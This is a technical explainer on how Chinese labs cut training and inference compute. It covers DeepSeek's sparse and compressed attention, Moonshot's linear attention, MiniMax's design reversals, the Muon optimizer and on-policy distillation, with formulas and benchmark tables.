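DeepSeek's experimental V3.2-Exp performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus, the model it replaced. DeepSeek gave both the same post-training, and they got nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, according to the IT news site Techzine. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an independent test with long documents. On other benchmarks, *DeepSeek's Latest LLM Pays Less Attention* reports small gains, especially in tool use, and equally small losses.

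DeepSeek used sparse attention throughout V3.2's post-training, so it saved compute during RL too. Post-training took more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, compared with 3.75% for R1-Zero's RL run. DeepSeek therefore used at least part of the compute it saved per token to do more RL.

### V4: a compressed cache

DSA still has to store an entry for every token. DeepSeek-V4 shortens the cache itself, using two kinds of layers that mostly alternate:

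- **Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA)** merges every four tokens into one entry. An indexer then picks the best entries for each query, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro and 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. Each entry is a weighted mix of eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, and the model learns the weights.
- **Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA)** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and lets each query read all of them. A million tokens shrink to about 7,800 entries, few enough to need no selection.

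A token can't use a summary of an unfinished block, so both kinds of layers also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic V3.2 needs to write one token, although it activates more parameters. Its KV cache is 10% of the size of V3.2's. V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's arithmetic and 7% of its cache. DeepSeek estimates that the V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common older design.

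These figures cover text generation, not training as a whole. They also depend on length, and typical RL rollouts are much shorter than a million tokens. The arithmetic figure doesn't translate directly into GPU-hours, because memory usually limits generation. For RL, the smaller cache may matter more, since a chip can generate more long answers at once and interrupted rollouts are quicker to save and reload.

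Even if generation took only 27% as many GPU-hours, the total cost of an agent run like Xiaomi's, where generation accounts for 43.8% of the cost, would fall by about 32%. Attention that needs less compute also speeds up the update, but the time spent on the rest of the model limits the gain. *Layerwise Repacking* (2026), a study of training with mixed kinds of attention, found that work other than attention, including the experts, took most of the time in the sparse layers it measured.

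V4 becomes less reliable at finding information in very long texts. In a test that asks for one of eight similar passages from a long conversation, V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. On questions about a million-token collection of documents, V4-Pro scores 62.0%, between Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.7%. These models differ in much more than attention, so we can't tell from the scores how much the compression reduces quality.

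### Moonshot's linear attention

Moonshot also began with sparse attention. *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), published in February, the same month as NSA, divides the text into blocks and lets each query read only the most relevant ones, much as a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few experts. A model using MoBA can switch back to full attention, and Moonshot was already using the method to serve long requests to its Kimi chatbot.

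Its later models mainly use linear attention, which drops softmax. Without it, the software doesn't need to keep each key and value separately. It can add their products to a single table $S$ and multiply the table by each new query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The table has the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so the work per token stays constant. But all entries share the same space, so old ones interfere with new ones. Suppose the text first gives a quantity as 3 and later corrects it to 5, and both tokens have the same key. In the simplest case, the table returns their sum, 8.

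A refinement called DeltaNet first looks up what the table holds for the key and then writes only the difference. It would find 3 in the example, add 2 and return 5. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the whole table by a number below 1 at each step, so that old entries fade. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), gives each row of the table its own rate of fading:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

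Here $\alpha_t$ holds the fading rates and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token overwrites the table's existing contents. A head can then forget some kinds of information quickly and keep others for a long time. According to codepointer, the table in Kimi K3 is 128 by 128 for each head. An ordinary cache with the same head size stores that many numbers for only 64 tokens.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, tested KDA in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Three of every four layers used KDA, and the fourth used multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's version of full attention with a compact cache. This mix cut the KV cache by up to 75%, and the model generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. It scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, against 47.2 for a model with MLA in every layer and 47.9 for one that used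 Gated DeltaNet instead of KDA.

Moonshot also trained the hybrid and the full-attention model on mathematics problems with the same RL recipe. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid learned better. But Moonshot was testing its own design, and the model was small.

K3 uses the same design in a far larger model, with 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in overall scaling efficiency over K2, which it attributes to KDA and several changes unrelated to attention.

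Serving such a model requires different software. When many requests start with the same text, as an agent's do, the software normally stores the cache for that text and reuses it. An ordinary cache has separate entries for each token, so the software can reuse it up to any point in the text. A KDA table blends all the tokens together, so the software can reuse it only from points where it saved a copy. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, reports that they had to redesign this part of vLLM for K3. The change also helps other models with linear attention.

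### Chinese labs borrow from each other

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the new model keeps the 69 KDA layers and replaces the 24 MLA layers with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Each query in those 24 layers now attends to up to 2,048 positions instead of the whole text.

The table compares the designs for one layer when the model generates the millionth token. An entry is the key and value of one token or one compressed group of tokens, and entry sizes differ somewhat between models.

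| Design | Entries read for the new token | Entries stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| DSA (V3.2, K3.1 Pro) | 2,048, after a quick scan of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| CSA (V4-Pro) | 1,024 and the last 128 tokens, after a quick scan of 250,000 | 250,000 |
| HCA (V4-Pro) | 7,800 and the last 128 tokens | 7,800 |
| KDA (K3, K3.1 Pro) | One fixed table | The equivalent of 64 |

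K3.1 Pro's change therefore saves reading and arithmetic but little memory, because every earlier token must stay available in case the next query selects it. Zhipu has also combined the two companies' ideas. Raschka notes that its GLM-5.3-Flash uses KDA alongside MLA and DSA.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax was the first to use linear attention in a large open reasoning model. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, has one softmax attention block after every seven blocks of "lightning attention", a linear variant that avoids unnecessary memory traffic. *MiniMax-M1* calculates that M1 needs less than half as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 to write 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many to write 100,000. This saving helped keep the RL run described earlier inexpensive.

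Linear attention also made RL harder, because the clipping problem that led MiniMax to replace GRPO with CISPO was especially severe in M1's hybrid design.

Four months later, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) gave its reasons in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*:

- **Quality.** The hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several facts. MiniMax built a special test and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. It could not rule out other weaknesses at even larger scale.
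- **The cost of finding out.** On harder tasks, it takes far more compute to tell whether one design is better than another. MiniMax called this ironic, because the purpose of efficient attention is to save compute.
- **Software.** In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens. In practice, memory traffic slows it even during training, it is more sensitive to rounding, and software for reusing stored text was immature.

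MiniMax had also tried using further pre-training to limit some of a model's attention to a window of recent tokens. Performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. MiniMax's explanation was that the model learns early in pre-training which distant tokens to attend to, and later training can hardly change this.

DeepSeek's conversion of V3.1 a month earlier had worked, probably in part because DSA can still select any earlier token, while a window covers only recent ones.

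In its M2 post, MiniMax predicted that the benefits of efficient attention would grow as texts became longer and the growth of computing power slowed. Some readers still took the post as proof that efficient attention had failed. tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said so.

MiniMax returned to compute-saving attention in May 2026, this time choosing sparse rather than linear attention. According to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the company announced that the design for its M3 model reads text 9.7 times as fast and writes 15.6 times as fast at a million tokens. The company's figures are for the longest texts, where sparse attention helps most.

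### Earlier work in the United States and Europe

Sparse attention began in the United States. *Layerwise Repacking* credits OpenAI's Sparse Transformer, from 2019, with establishing it as a way to process long texts with less computation. A year later, the Allen Institute's Longformer combined a window of recent tokens with a few tokens that every position can attend to. Methods that select tokens by their content are about as old. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists among earlier work Google's Routing Transformer of 2020, which groups similar tokens and compares them only within their group.

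Western developers also used sparse attention in released models before DeepSeek did. Chen Zhang's history of sparse attention starts with the French company Mistral, whose 2023 model limited each layer to the previous 4,096 tokens. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) alternated layers limited to nearby tokens with layers that cover the whole text, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) also use windows of nearby tokens. These designs fix in advance which tokens a layer can use. DeepSeek's contribution was to make selection by content work in a very large model, in training as well as in use.

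Linear attention has a similar history. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues, mostly in Switzerland, published an influential version in 2020. SemiAnalysis's primer on Kimi K3 traces KDA from that version through DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Songlin Yang, then at MIT, and colleagues made DeltaNet practical to train in 2024, and Yang developed Gated DeltaNet with Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh of Nvidia. Yang also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*, so the idea reached Moonshot partly through a collaborator. *FlyWheel* (2026), a paper on attention software for Google's TPU chips, cites the work on DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear.

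Other Chinese companies adopted an existing US design. Tencent's reasoning model Hunyuan-T1 uses Mamba, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton developed as an alternative to attention. Mamba also has a fixed-size memory.

Borrowing now goes both ways. *Complex KDA* (2026), by a team with German and Swiss funding, analyses and extends Moonshot's design, using public supercomputers in Germany, Italy, Spain and Portugal.

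## Muon: an optimizer from the United States, scaled up in China

Muon reduces the number of tokens a model has to train on, whereas sparse and linear attention reduce the computation for each token. It is an optimizer, the part of the training software that uses the gradients to update the model's parameters. For nearly a decade the default optimizer was AdamW, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A group led by the US researcher Keller Jordan published Muon in late 2024, and Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have since trained their flagship models with it.

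Nearly all the evidence that Muon saves compute comes from pre-training. Moonshot also uses Muon for RL but has not published how much compute that saves.

### How AdamW and Muon set the size of a step

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter $\theta$: the average gradient $m$ and the average squared gradient $v$. Leaving out some small corrections, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda\theta\Big)$$

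The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size, and the weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 for a parameter whose gradient is always 0.001, and also for one whose gradient is always 2. If the gradient keeps flipping between 2 and −2, $m$ stays close to 0 and the parameter barely moves.

AdamW treats each parameter separately, although the parameters of a layer form a matrix. Muon works on the whole matrix. It keeps one running total of past gradients, $M$, which has the same shape as the layer. Any matrix splits into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value:

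$$M = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Jordan's group found that a few directions usually dominate the updates of a language model, and suspected that the weak ones matter for learning too. Muon therefore replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^\top$, in which every direction has a strength of 1.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would take too long, so Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. The simplest version repeats the step

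$$X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5\,XX^\top X$$

Multiplying out $XX^\top X$ gives $U\Sigma^3V^\top$, because the inner directions cancel. Each step therefore leaves the directions alone and changes every singular value $x$ to $1.5x - 0.5x^3$. Take an update with one strong and one weak direction:

| Step | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1495 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2226 |
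| 3 | 1 | 0.3284 |

The strong direction is now three times as strong as the weak one, down from ten times. The weak one needs five more steps to come within 1% of the strong one. Jordan's group chose a polynomial that works faster, $3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$. Starting from the original values, two steps bring the weak one to 0.99 and the strong one to 1.11. The group found that errors of up to about 0.3 did not harm training. Muon normally runs five steps.

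Researchers disagree about whether Muon works because it equalizes the singular values of each update. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report in *Muon is Not That Special* that random or even inverted singular values work just as well.

Muon also saves memory because it stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at four bytes per number, the second average takes about 2.7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 34 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The saving is slightly smaller in practice because developers usually keep AdamW for the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

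### From a speed contest to Moonshot

Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed quality as fast as possible. On 15 October 2024 Jordan's group replaced AdamW with Muon and raised the training speed by 35%. Contestants were free to return to AdamW, but the next 12 records, set by seven different researchers, all used Muon. Jordan reports in *Muon optimizer* that Muon improved data efficiency by more than 30% and added less than 3% to the running time.

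The idea of equalising the directions of an update predates Muon. David Carlson and colleagues tried it on other kinds of model in 2015, and the Shampoo optimizer of 2018 is closely related mathematically. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tested a method much like Muon, but found that a well-tuned standard optimizer beat it. Jordan's group moved the averaging of gradients so that it came before the orthogonalisation (the step that equalises the directions) and made that step fast.

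In December 2024 the group still did not know whether Muon would work for models above 20 billion parameters, or whether a large cluster could share out the computation. Jianlin Su of Moonshot had already written an appreciation of Muon before the year was out. In February 2025 Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported how Moonshot had scaled it up. They had to solve several problems:

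- **Growing weights.** In a long run, some weights grew so large that Muon lost its early lead over AdamW. Moonshot added AdamW's weight decay, which fixed this.
- **Uneven steps.** Once all the directions have equal strength, the typical change to a parameter depends on the shape of its matrix. It is 1/64 for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and only 1/128 for one of 4,096 by 16,384. Moonshot rescales each update to cancel the difference and to match the usual size of AdamW's updates, so developers can keep the learning rate they tuned for AdamW.
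- **Split matrices.** Each chip can run AdamW on its own slice of a matrix, but Muon needs the whole matrix. Moonshot's software gathers the pieces, computes the update and discards what each chip does not need. This adds at most 25% to the optimizer's communication between chips.

### What Moonshot measured

Liu and colleagues trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with each optimizer, on 9 to 39 billion tokens. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, so if the choice of settings favoured either side, it favoured AdamW. They then fitted a curve for each optimizer, relating the loss (the model's prediction error) to the compute $C$:

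$$\text{Muon: } 2.506\,C^{-0.052} \qquad \text{AdamW: } 2.608\,C^{-0.054}$$

Comparing the curves, they estimated that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's training operations to reach the same loss, a gain of 1.9 times.

The curves also suggest that Muon's gain shrinks with scale, because AdamW's curve falls slightly faster. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the share of AdamW's compute that Muon needs by about 1.09. Moonshot's later Kimi K2 took nearly 10,000 times as much compute to pre-train as the largest of these test models, which would raise the share from 52% to about 74%. Rounding in the exponents alone could put that figure anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so this is weak evidence about K2, but it is a reason not to apply the twofold figure to frontier models.

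Moonshot also trained a larger pair of models that differed only in the optimizer. Both were mixture-of-experts models with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model solved 37.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and the AdamW model solved 29.3%. On MATH, the Muon model scored 19.8% and the AdamW model 16.1%. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 60.4% and 60.2%, and AdamW was ahead on one reasoning test.

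### MuonClip and later versions

Moonshot ran into a new problem when it scaled Muon further. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the relevance scores inside attention quickly rose above 1,000. Softmax turns widely separated scores into all-or-nothing weights, which can make training unstable. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error from which some runs never recover.

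*Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's remedy, MuonClip, which adds a rule called QK-Clip to Muon. After each update, the software checks the largest score that each attention head produced. If the score $S$ is above a limit $\tau$, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. K2 used a limit of 100, so a head that reached 400 would have both sets of weights halved, and its scores would fall by a factor of four. (The rule differs slightly for some of the weights in K2's compact form of attention.)

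Moonshot pre-trained K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. Attention scores hit the limit early in the run and settled below it after about 30% of the steps. Avoiding failed runs saves compute, but the amount is hard to measure, as with the update rules for RL. Loss spikes remain a concern with optimizers of this type, and *EnergyCal* (2026) proposes another way to control them in mixture-of-experts models.

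DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but switched to Muon for V4, crediting Jordan's group and Moonshot. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's version of Muon runs ten Newton-Schulz steps instead of five. The first eight use Jordan's polynomial, and the last two use $2x - 1.5x^3 + 0.5x^5$, which turns a singular value of 1.11 into 1.01 and then 1.0001. Liu and colleagues had also tried ten steps, but found the extra accuracy did not improve the model. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip because V4 normalises its queries and keys before comparing them.

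Ordinary Muon orthogonalises the query weights of all attention heads as one matrix, although different heads learn different things. A more recent version, Per-Head Muon, orthogonalises each head's weights separately. Moonshot used it for Kimi K3 but did not say in its announcement how much of the model's efficiency gain came from it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the per-head version also beat ordinary Muon in DeepSeek's tests, and notes that Zhipu had found the same for GLM-5. DeepSeek has replaced Adam for the token layers too, with a related method that, like Muon, stores only one running average.

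### Comparisons by other groups

Other groups generally confirm that Muon beats AdamW, but several find a smaller gain than Moonshot did. *Muon* (2025), a study of small models, found a gain close to Moonshot's. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by the open-source Marin project, tuned every optimizer thoroughly and found a smaller gain. The US company Essential AI also found a smaller gain in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). The table converts their results to efficiency gains.

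| Study | Size of models, in parameters | What it measured | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | Operations to reach the same loss | 1.9× |
| *Muon* | Small | Operations to reach the same loss | 1.9× to 2.1× |
| *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | Training steps | 1.3× to 1.4× |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 0.1 to 4 billion | Tokens to reach the same loss | 1.1× to 1.2× |

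According to the Marin study's abstract, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW*, the speed-up of many new optimizers shrinks as models grow, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot's own curves trend in the same direction.

The estimates differ so much partly because loss falls slowly as compute increases. On Moonshot's AdamW curve, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.7%. If slightly wrong settings leave the AdamW model's loss 1% too high, it will seem to need 20% more compute than it does. The Marin team also warns that short tests can mislead, because one optimizer may overtake another later in training.

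Tests from 2026 support Muon but don't settle the size of the gain. *LoopTitan* (2026) trained small mixture-of-experts models on 5 billion tokens, and every model trained with both optimizers had a lower loss with Muon. For one design the loss was 2.4% lower, many times the variation between repeated runs. Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 72 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let a developer use more chips at once and finish sooner, even where they save no compute.

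All these comparisons must also account for the computation that Muon itself adds. Jordan's group estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the arithmetic of a run like Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. *Dion* (2025) argues that this estimate assumes no chip repeats another's work, whereas Moonshot's software does repeat some. It concludes that Muon's own arithmetic would hold up training at that size. The problem grows with model size, because doubling the sides of a square matrix multiplies the work of orthogonalising it by eight.

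Moonshot largely avoided this, and *Dion3* (2026) explains why. Moonshot's mixture-of-experts models consist mostly of small matrices, and the way it divides a model across chips spreads the Newton-Schulz work with little communication. Older versions of the US software it used, PyTorch and Megatron-LM, also happened to store data in a way that suited Muon. Chinese labs had chosen mixture-of-experts models before Muon existed, so Muon was easier for them to adopt than for a developer of dense models like Llama.

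### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Muon helps much less with a model already pre-trained with another optimizer. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with Muon, it scored slightly lower than with Adam on all four tests, including four points lower on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Their own model did best when they used Muon for both pre-training and fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon matched or barely beat AdamW on every dataset. Muon still saves memory, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Where that study could compare the two optimizers directly, training with Muon took up to 1.2 times as long.

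Moonshot's fine-tuning results led it to keep Muon for K2's post-training, including RL. *Kimi K2* does not compare Muon with AdamW at that stage, so K2 shows that RL with Muon works at a trillion parameters but not that Muon saves compute. Jen's *Sharing field notes from a small-scale GRPO + Muon experiment* describes four ways training failed at a very small scale, and the model learned only in a narrow range of settings.

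Muon can also be expected to gain less in RL, because orthogonalising a matrix takes the same work however many tokens are in the batch, and RL batches are often smaller than those in pre-training. K2 activates 8 of its 384 experts for each token, so an average expert processes one token in 48. In pre-training, with 67 million tokens per batch, Muon adds roughly 0.6% to the arithmetic of updating an expert, assuming no chips duplicate work. For an RL batch of 512 answers of 10,000 tokens each, the same calculation gives about 7%. Muon could still save compute overall if it needed fewer RL steps, because each step avoided would also save generating a whole batch of answers, but this has yet to be measured.

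### Back to the United States

Muon is now part of the standard US training software. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI models, includes it and lets developers choose between Jordan's scaling rule and Moonshot's. Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for training large models, can spread Muon's Newton-Schulz steps over many chips. Essential AI recommends Muon as a direct replacement for AdamW. According to Mintlify, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source chatbot project, uses Muon for most weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say publicly which optimizer they use for their main models.

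The idea thus moved quickly and publicly from the United States to China and back. Moonshot published its scaling study about four months after Muon's first speed record, and Essential AI published its own tests three months after that. Jordan's group had neither the chips nor the money to try Muon at scale, and one member, Yuchen Jin, supplied most of its computing time. Moonshot had far more chips and money, though fewer chips than the largest US labs, and it released its code and model. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot said it wanted to learn more from each token because good training text is scarce, a problem US labs also face.

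## On-policy distillation: merging specialist models without a joint RL run

A finished model has to handle mathematics, programming, tool use and ordinary conversation, and each needs its own kind of RL and its own way of scoring answers. If a lab trains them all in one joint run, progress in one field can undo progress in another, and if it trains them one after another, the model may lose the skills it learned first. Since the beginning of 2026, several Chinese labs and Nvidia have used on-policy distillation to avoid both problems. They train a separate specialist for each field and then train a single model to match all the specialists.

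In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). US companies have accused Chinese labs of distilling US models, but the teachers in this section are mostly the labs' own models.

### How the student learns

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi:

1. The lab fine-tunes a base model on examples from every field.
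2. It makes one copy of this model per field and trains each copy with the RL recipe that suits the field. These copies are the specialists.
3. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and writes its own answer to a question from one of the fields.
4. The specialist for that field reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
5. The training software moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

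The method is "on-policy" because the student writes the answers it trains on. In older forms of distillation, the student trains on text written by the teacher. If it later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to continue from there.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as a weighted sum over the $N$ specialists:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

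Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. At one position in an answer it is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the specialist gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.66 − 0.25 + 0, or about 0.41. It would be zero if the two models agreed.

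Many labs use a simpler estimate that looks only at the token the student actually wrote:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In the example, the student's most likely token gets −1.10, the second gets +0.85 and the third gets 0. These values replace the advantage in GRPO, so existing RL software needs few changes.

### One score per token

Distillation gives each token its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token of an answer the same one. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* includes an example in which a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text.

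Distillation also avoids the compute GRPO wastes on groups of answers that all get the same reward. A specialist's probabilities are informative even then, so one answer per question is enough. The software can score an answer before it is finished, and it needs no grader. The specialist doesn't generate any text, so scoring takes a single forward pass.

### A tenth of the compute, with a teacher at hand

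The best-known measurement comes from Alibaba. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same checkpoint and using only math and code questions:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours (chip not named) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | |
| After RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
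| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left that share unchanged.

But the 1,800 GPU-hours do not include the compute used to train the teachers, Qwen's 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter models, which had already gone through RL. Distillation still saves compute for a company that sells models in several sizes, because it can run RL on the large ones and distil them into the rest, as Qwen did for six smaller models. It doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the largest model, which has no stronger teacher.

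In October 2025 the US company Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with Qwen's openly available models. Its student model first trained on 400,000 examples and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating to two million examples, the company estimated that reaching 70% with more examples alone would have taken 9 times as many operations, or 30 times if a teacher model also had to generate the examples. The company did not run RL for comparison and used Qwen's reported RL figure instead.

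### DeepSeek-V4 replaces the joint run

DeepSeek instead used distillation to merge models of the same size. For V4, it kept most of V3.2's post-training pipeline but replaced the entire joint RL stage with on-policy distillation. It trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, and others for different lengths of reasoning. It fine-tuned each specialist and then trained it further using RL with GRPO. More than ten of these specialists then served as teachers for one student.

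DeepSeek therefore still does a great deal of RL. It says it switched to distillation to avoid the loss of performance that joint RL and parameter merging often cause.

Ma and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that merging by distillation may not save compute. Their three specialists, for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, trained on about 500,000 answers in total, about as many as a joint RL run used. Judging by the mix of fields in each batch, the student then needed roughly 100,000 more answers to level off during distillation. An answer takes less compute in distillation than in GRPO with a heavy grader, but the specialists' RL still accounts for most of the total.

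The gains come instead from training specialists in parallel and, when one run fails, restarting only that run. Since labs often restart RL to adjust settings, this could save a lot, but Ma and colleagues don't say how much. Distillation also produced a better model in their test, though joint RL scored higher on two of the five benchmarks.

A second group got a very different result with a 3-billion-parameter model. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, a project of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found that plain distillation did worse than joint RL. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method passed on to a single model:

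| Method | Ma and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | Gao and colleagues, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 88% | 49% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 86% | 72% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 94% | 36% |
| Distillation with balanced fields | Not tested | 83% |

Adding up the parameter changes requires no further training run, so it compares well on compute. However, the result is sensitive to how the parameters are combined. In Ma and colleagues' test, simply averaging the specialists' parameters passed on only 33%.

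### Why some fields lose out

Gao and colleagues traced most of the shortfall to answer length. Instruction-following questions made up 20.3% of the batch, but their answers are short, so they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens in the update, which mathematics and code dominated. Xiaomi's loss prevents this by dividing by the length of each answer, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

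Two other problems made the imbalance worse. The student catches up with some specialists sooner than others, so the signal fades faster in some fields. And when several updates use the same batch, the student's stored probabilities go out of date. Gao and colleagues gave each field a set share of the tokens, shifted the shares towards fields with the largest remaining gap, and recomputed the student's probabilities before each update. These changes raised the figure from 36% to 83%.

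Larger models show uneven transfer too. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the teacher scored 51.7% and the student rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%. The student's creative writing score fell by 3.9 points. Nvidia observed that scores on some benchmarks peak within a few steps and then decline, so there may be no single good point to stop training.

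A stronger teacher can also make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced their own math specialist with Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5% to 45.6%. In a variant that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. At the start, the student diverged from the Qwen teacher about five times as much as from the lab's own specialist. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have something new to offer. Distillation from a larger teacher probably worked for Qwen's 8-billion-parameter student because the student had first trained on text from its teachers.

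### Running ten teachers

Distillation needs a lot of memory. Even at four bits per parameter, ten specialists the size of V4-Pro would fill the memory of 100 chips that have 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek keeps the specialists in shared storage and loads each one only when there are answers for it to process.

The teachers' outputs are a bigger problem. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary because it found the one-token estimate noisy and often unstable. With more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and two bytes per number, a 10,000-token answer produces more than 2 gigabytes of teacher output, and a batch of 512 produces more than a terabyte. DeepSeek instead stores the list of numbers from the teacher's last layer, from which the software can quickly recompute the probabilities. In DeepSeek-V3 that list has 7,168 numbers per token, which would shrink the terabyte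 to about 73 gigabytes. The software also sorts the answers by teacher, so a chip only has to hold one teacher's weights for converting those numbers into probabilities at a time.

Xiaomi runs each teacher as a separate service. The software sends each answer to the right teacher as soon as it is finished, and the teacher processes it while the student generates others. This adds almost no time to the run, although the teachers still occupy chips. Xiaomi uses the one-token estimate and found that comparing 64 tokens did not improve the model.

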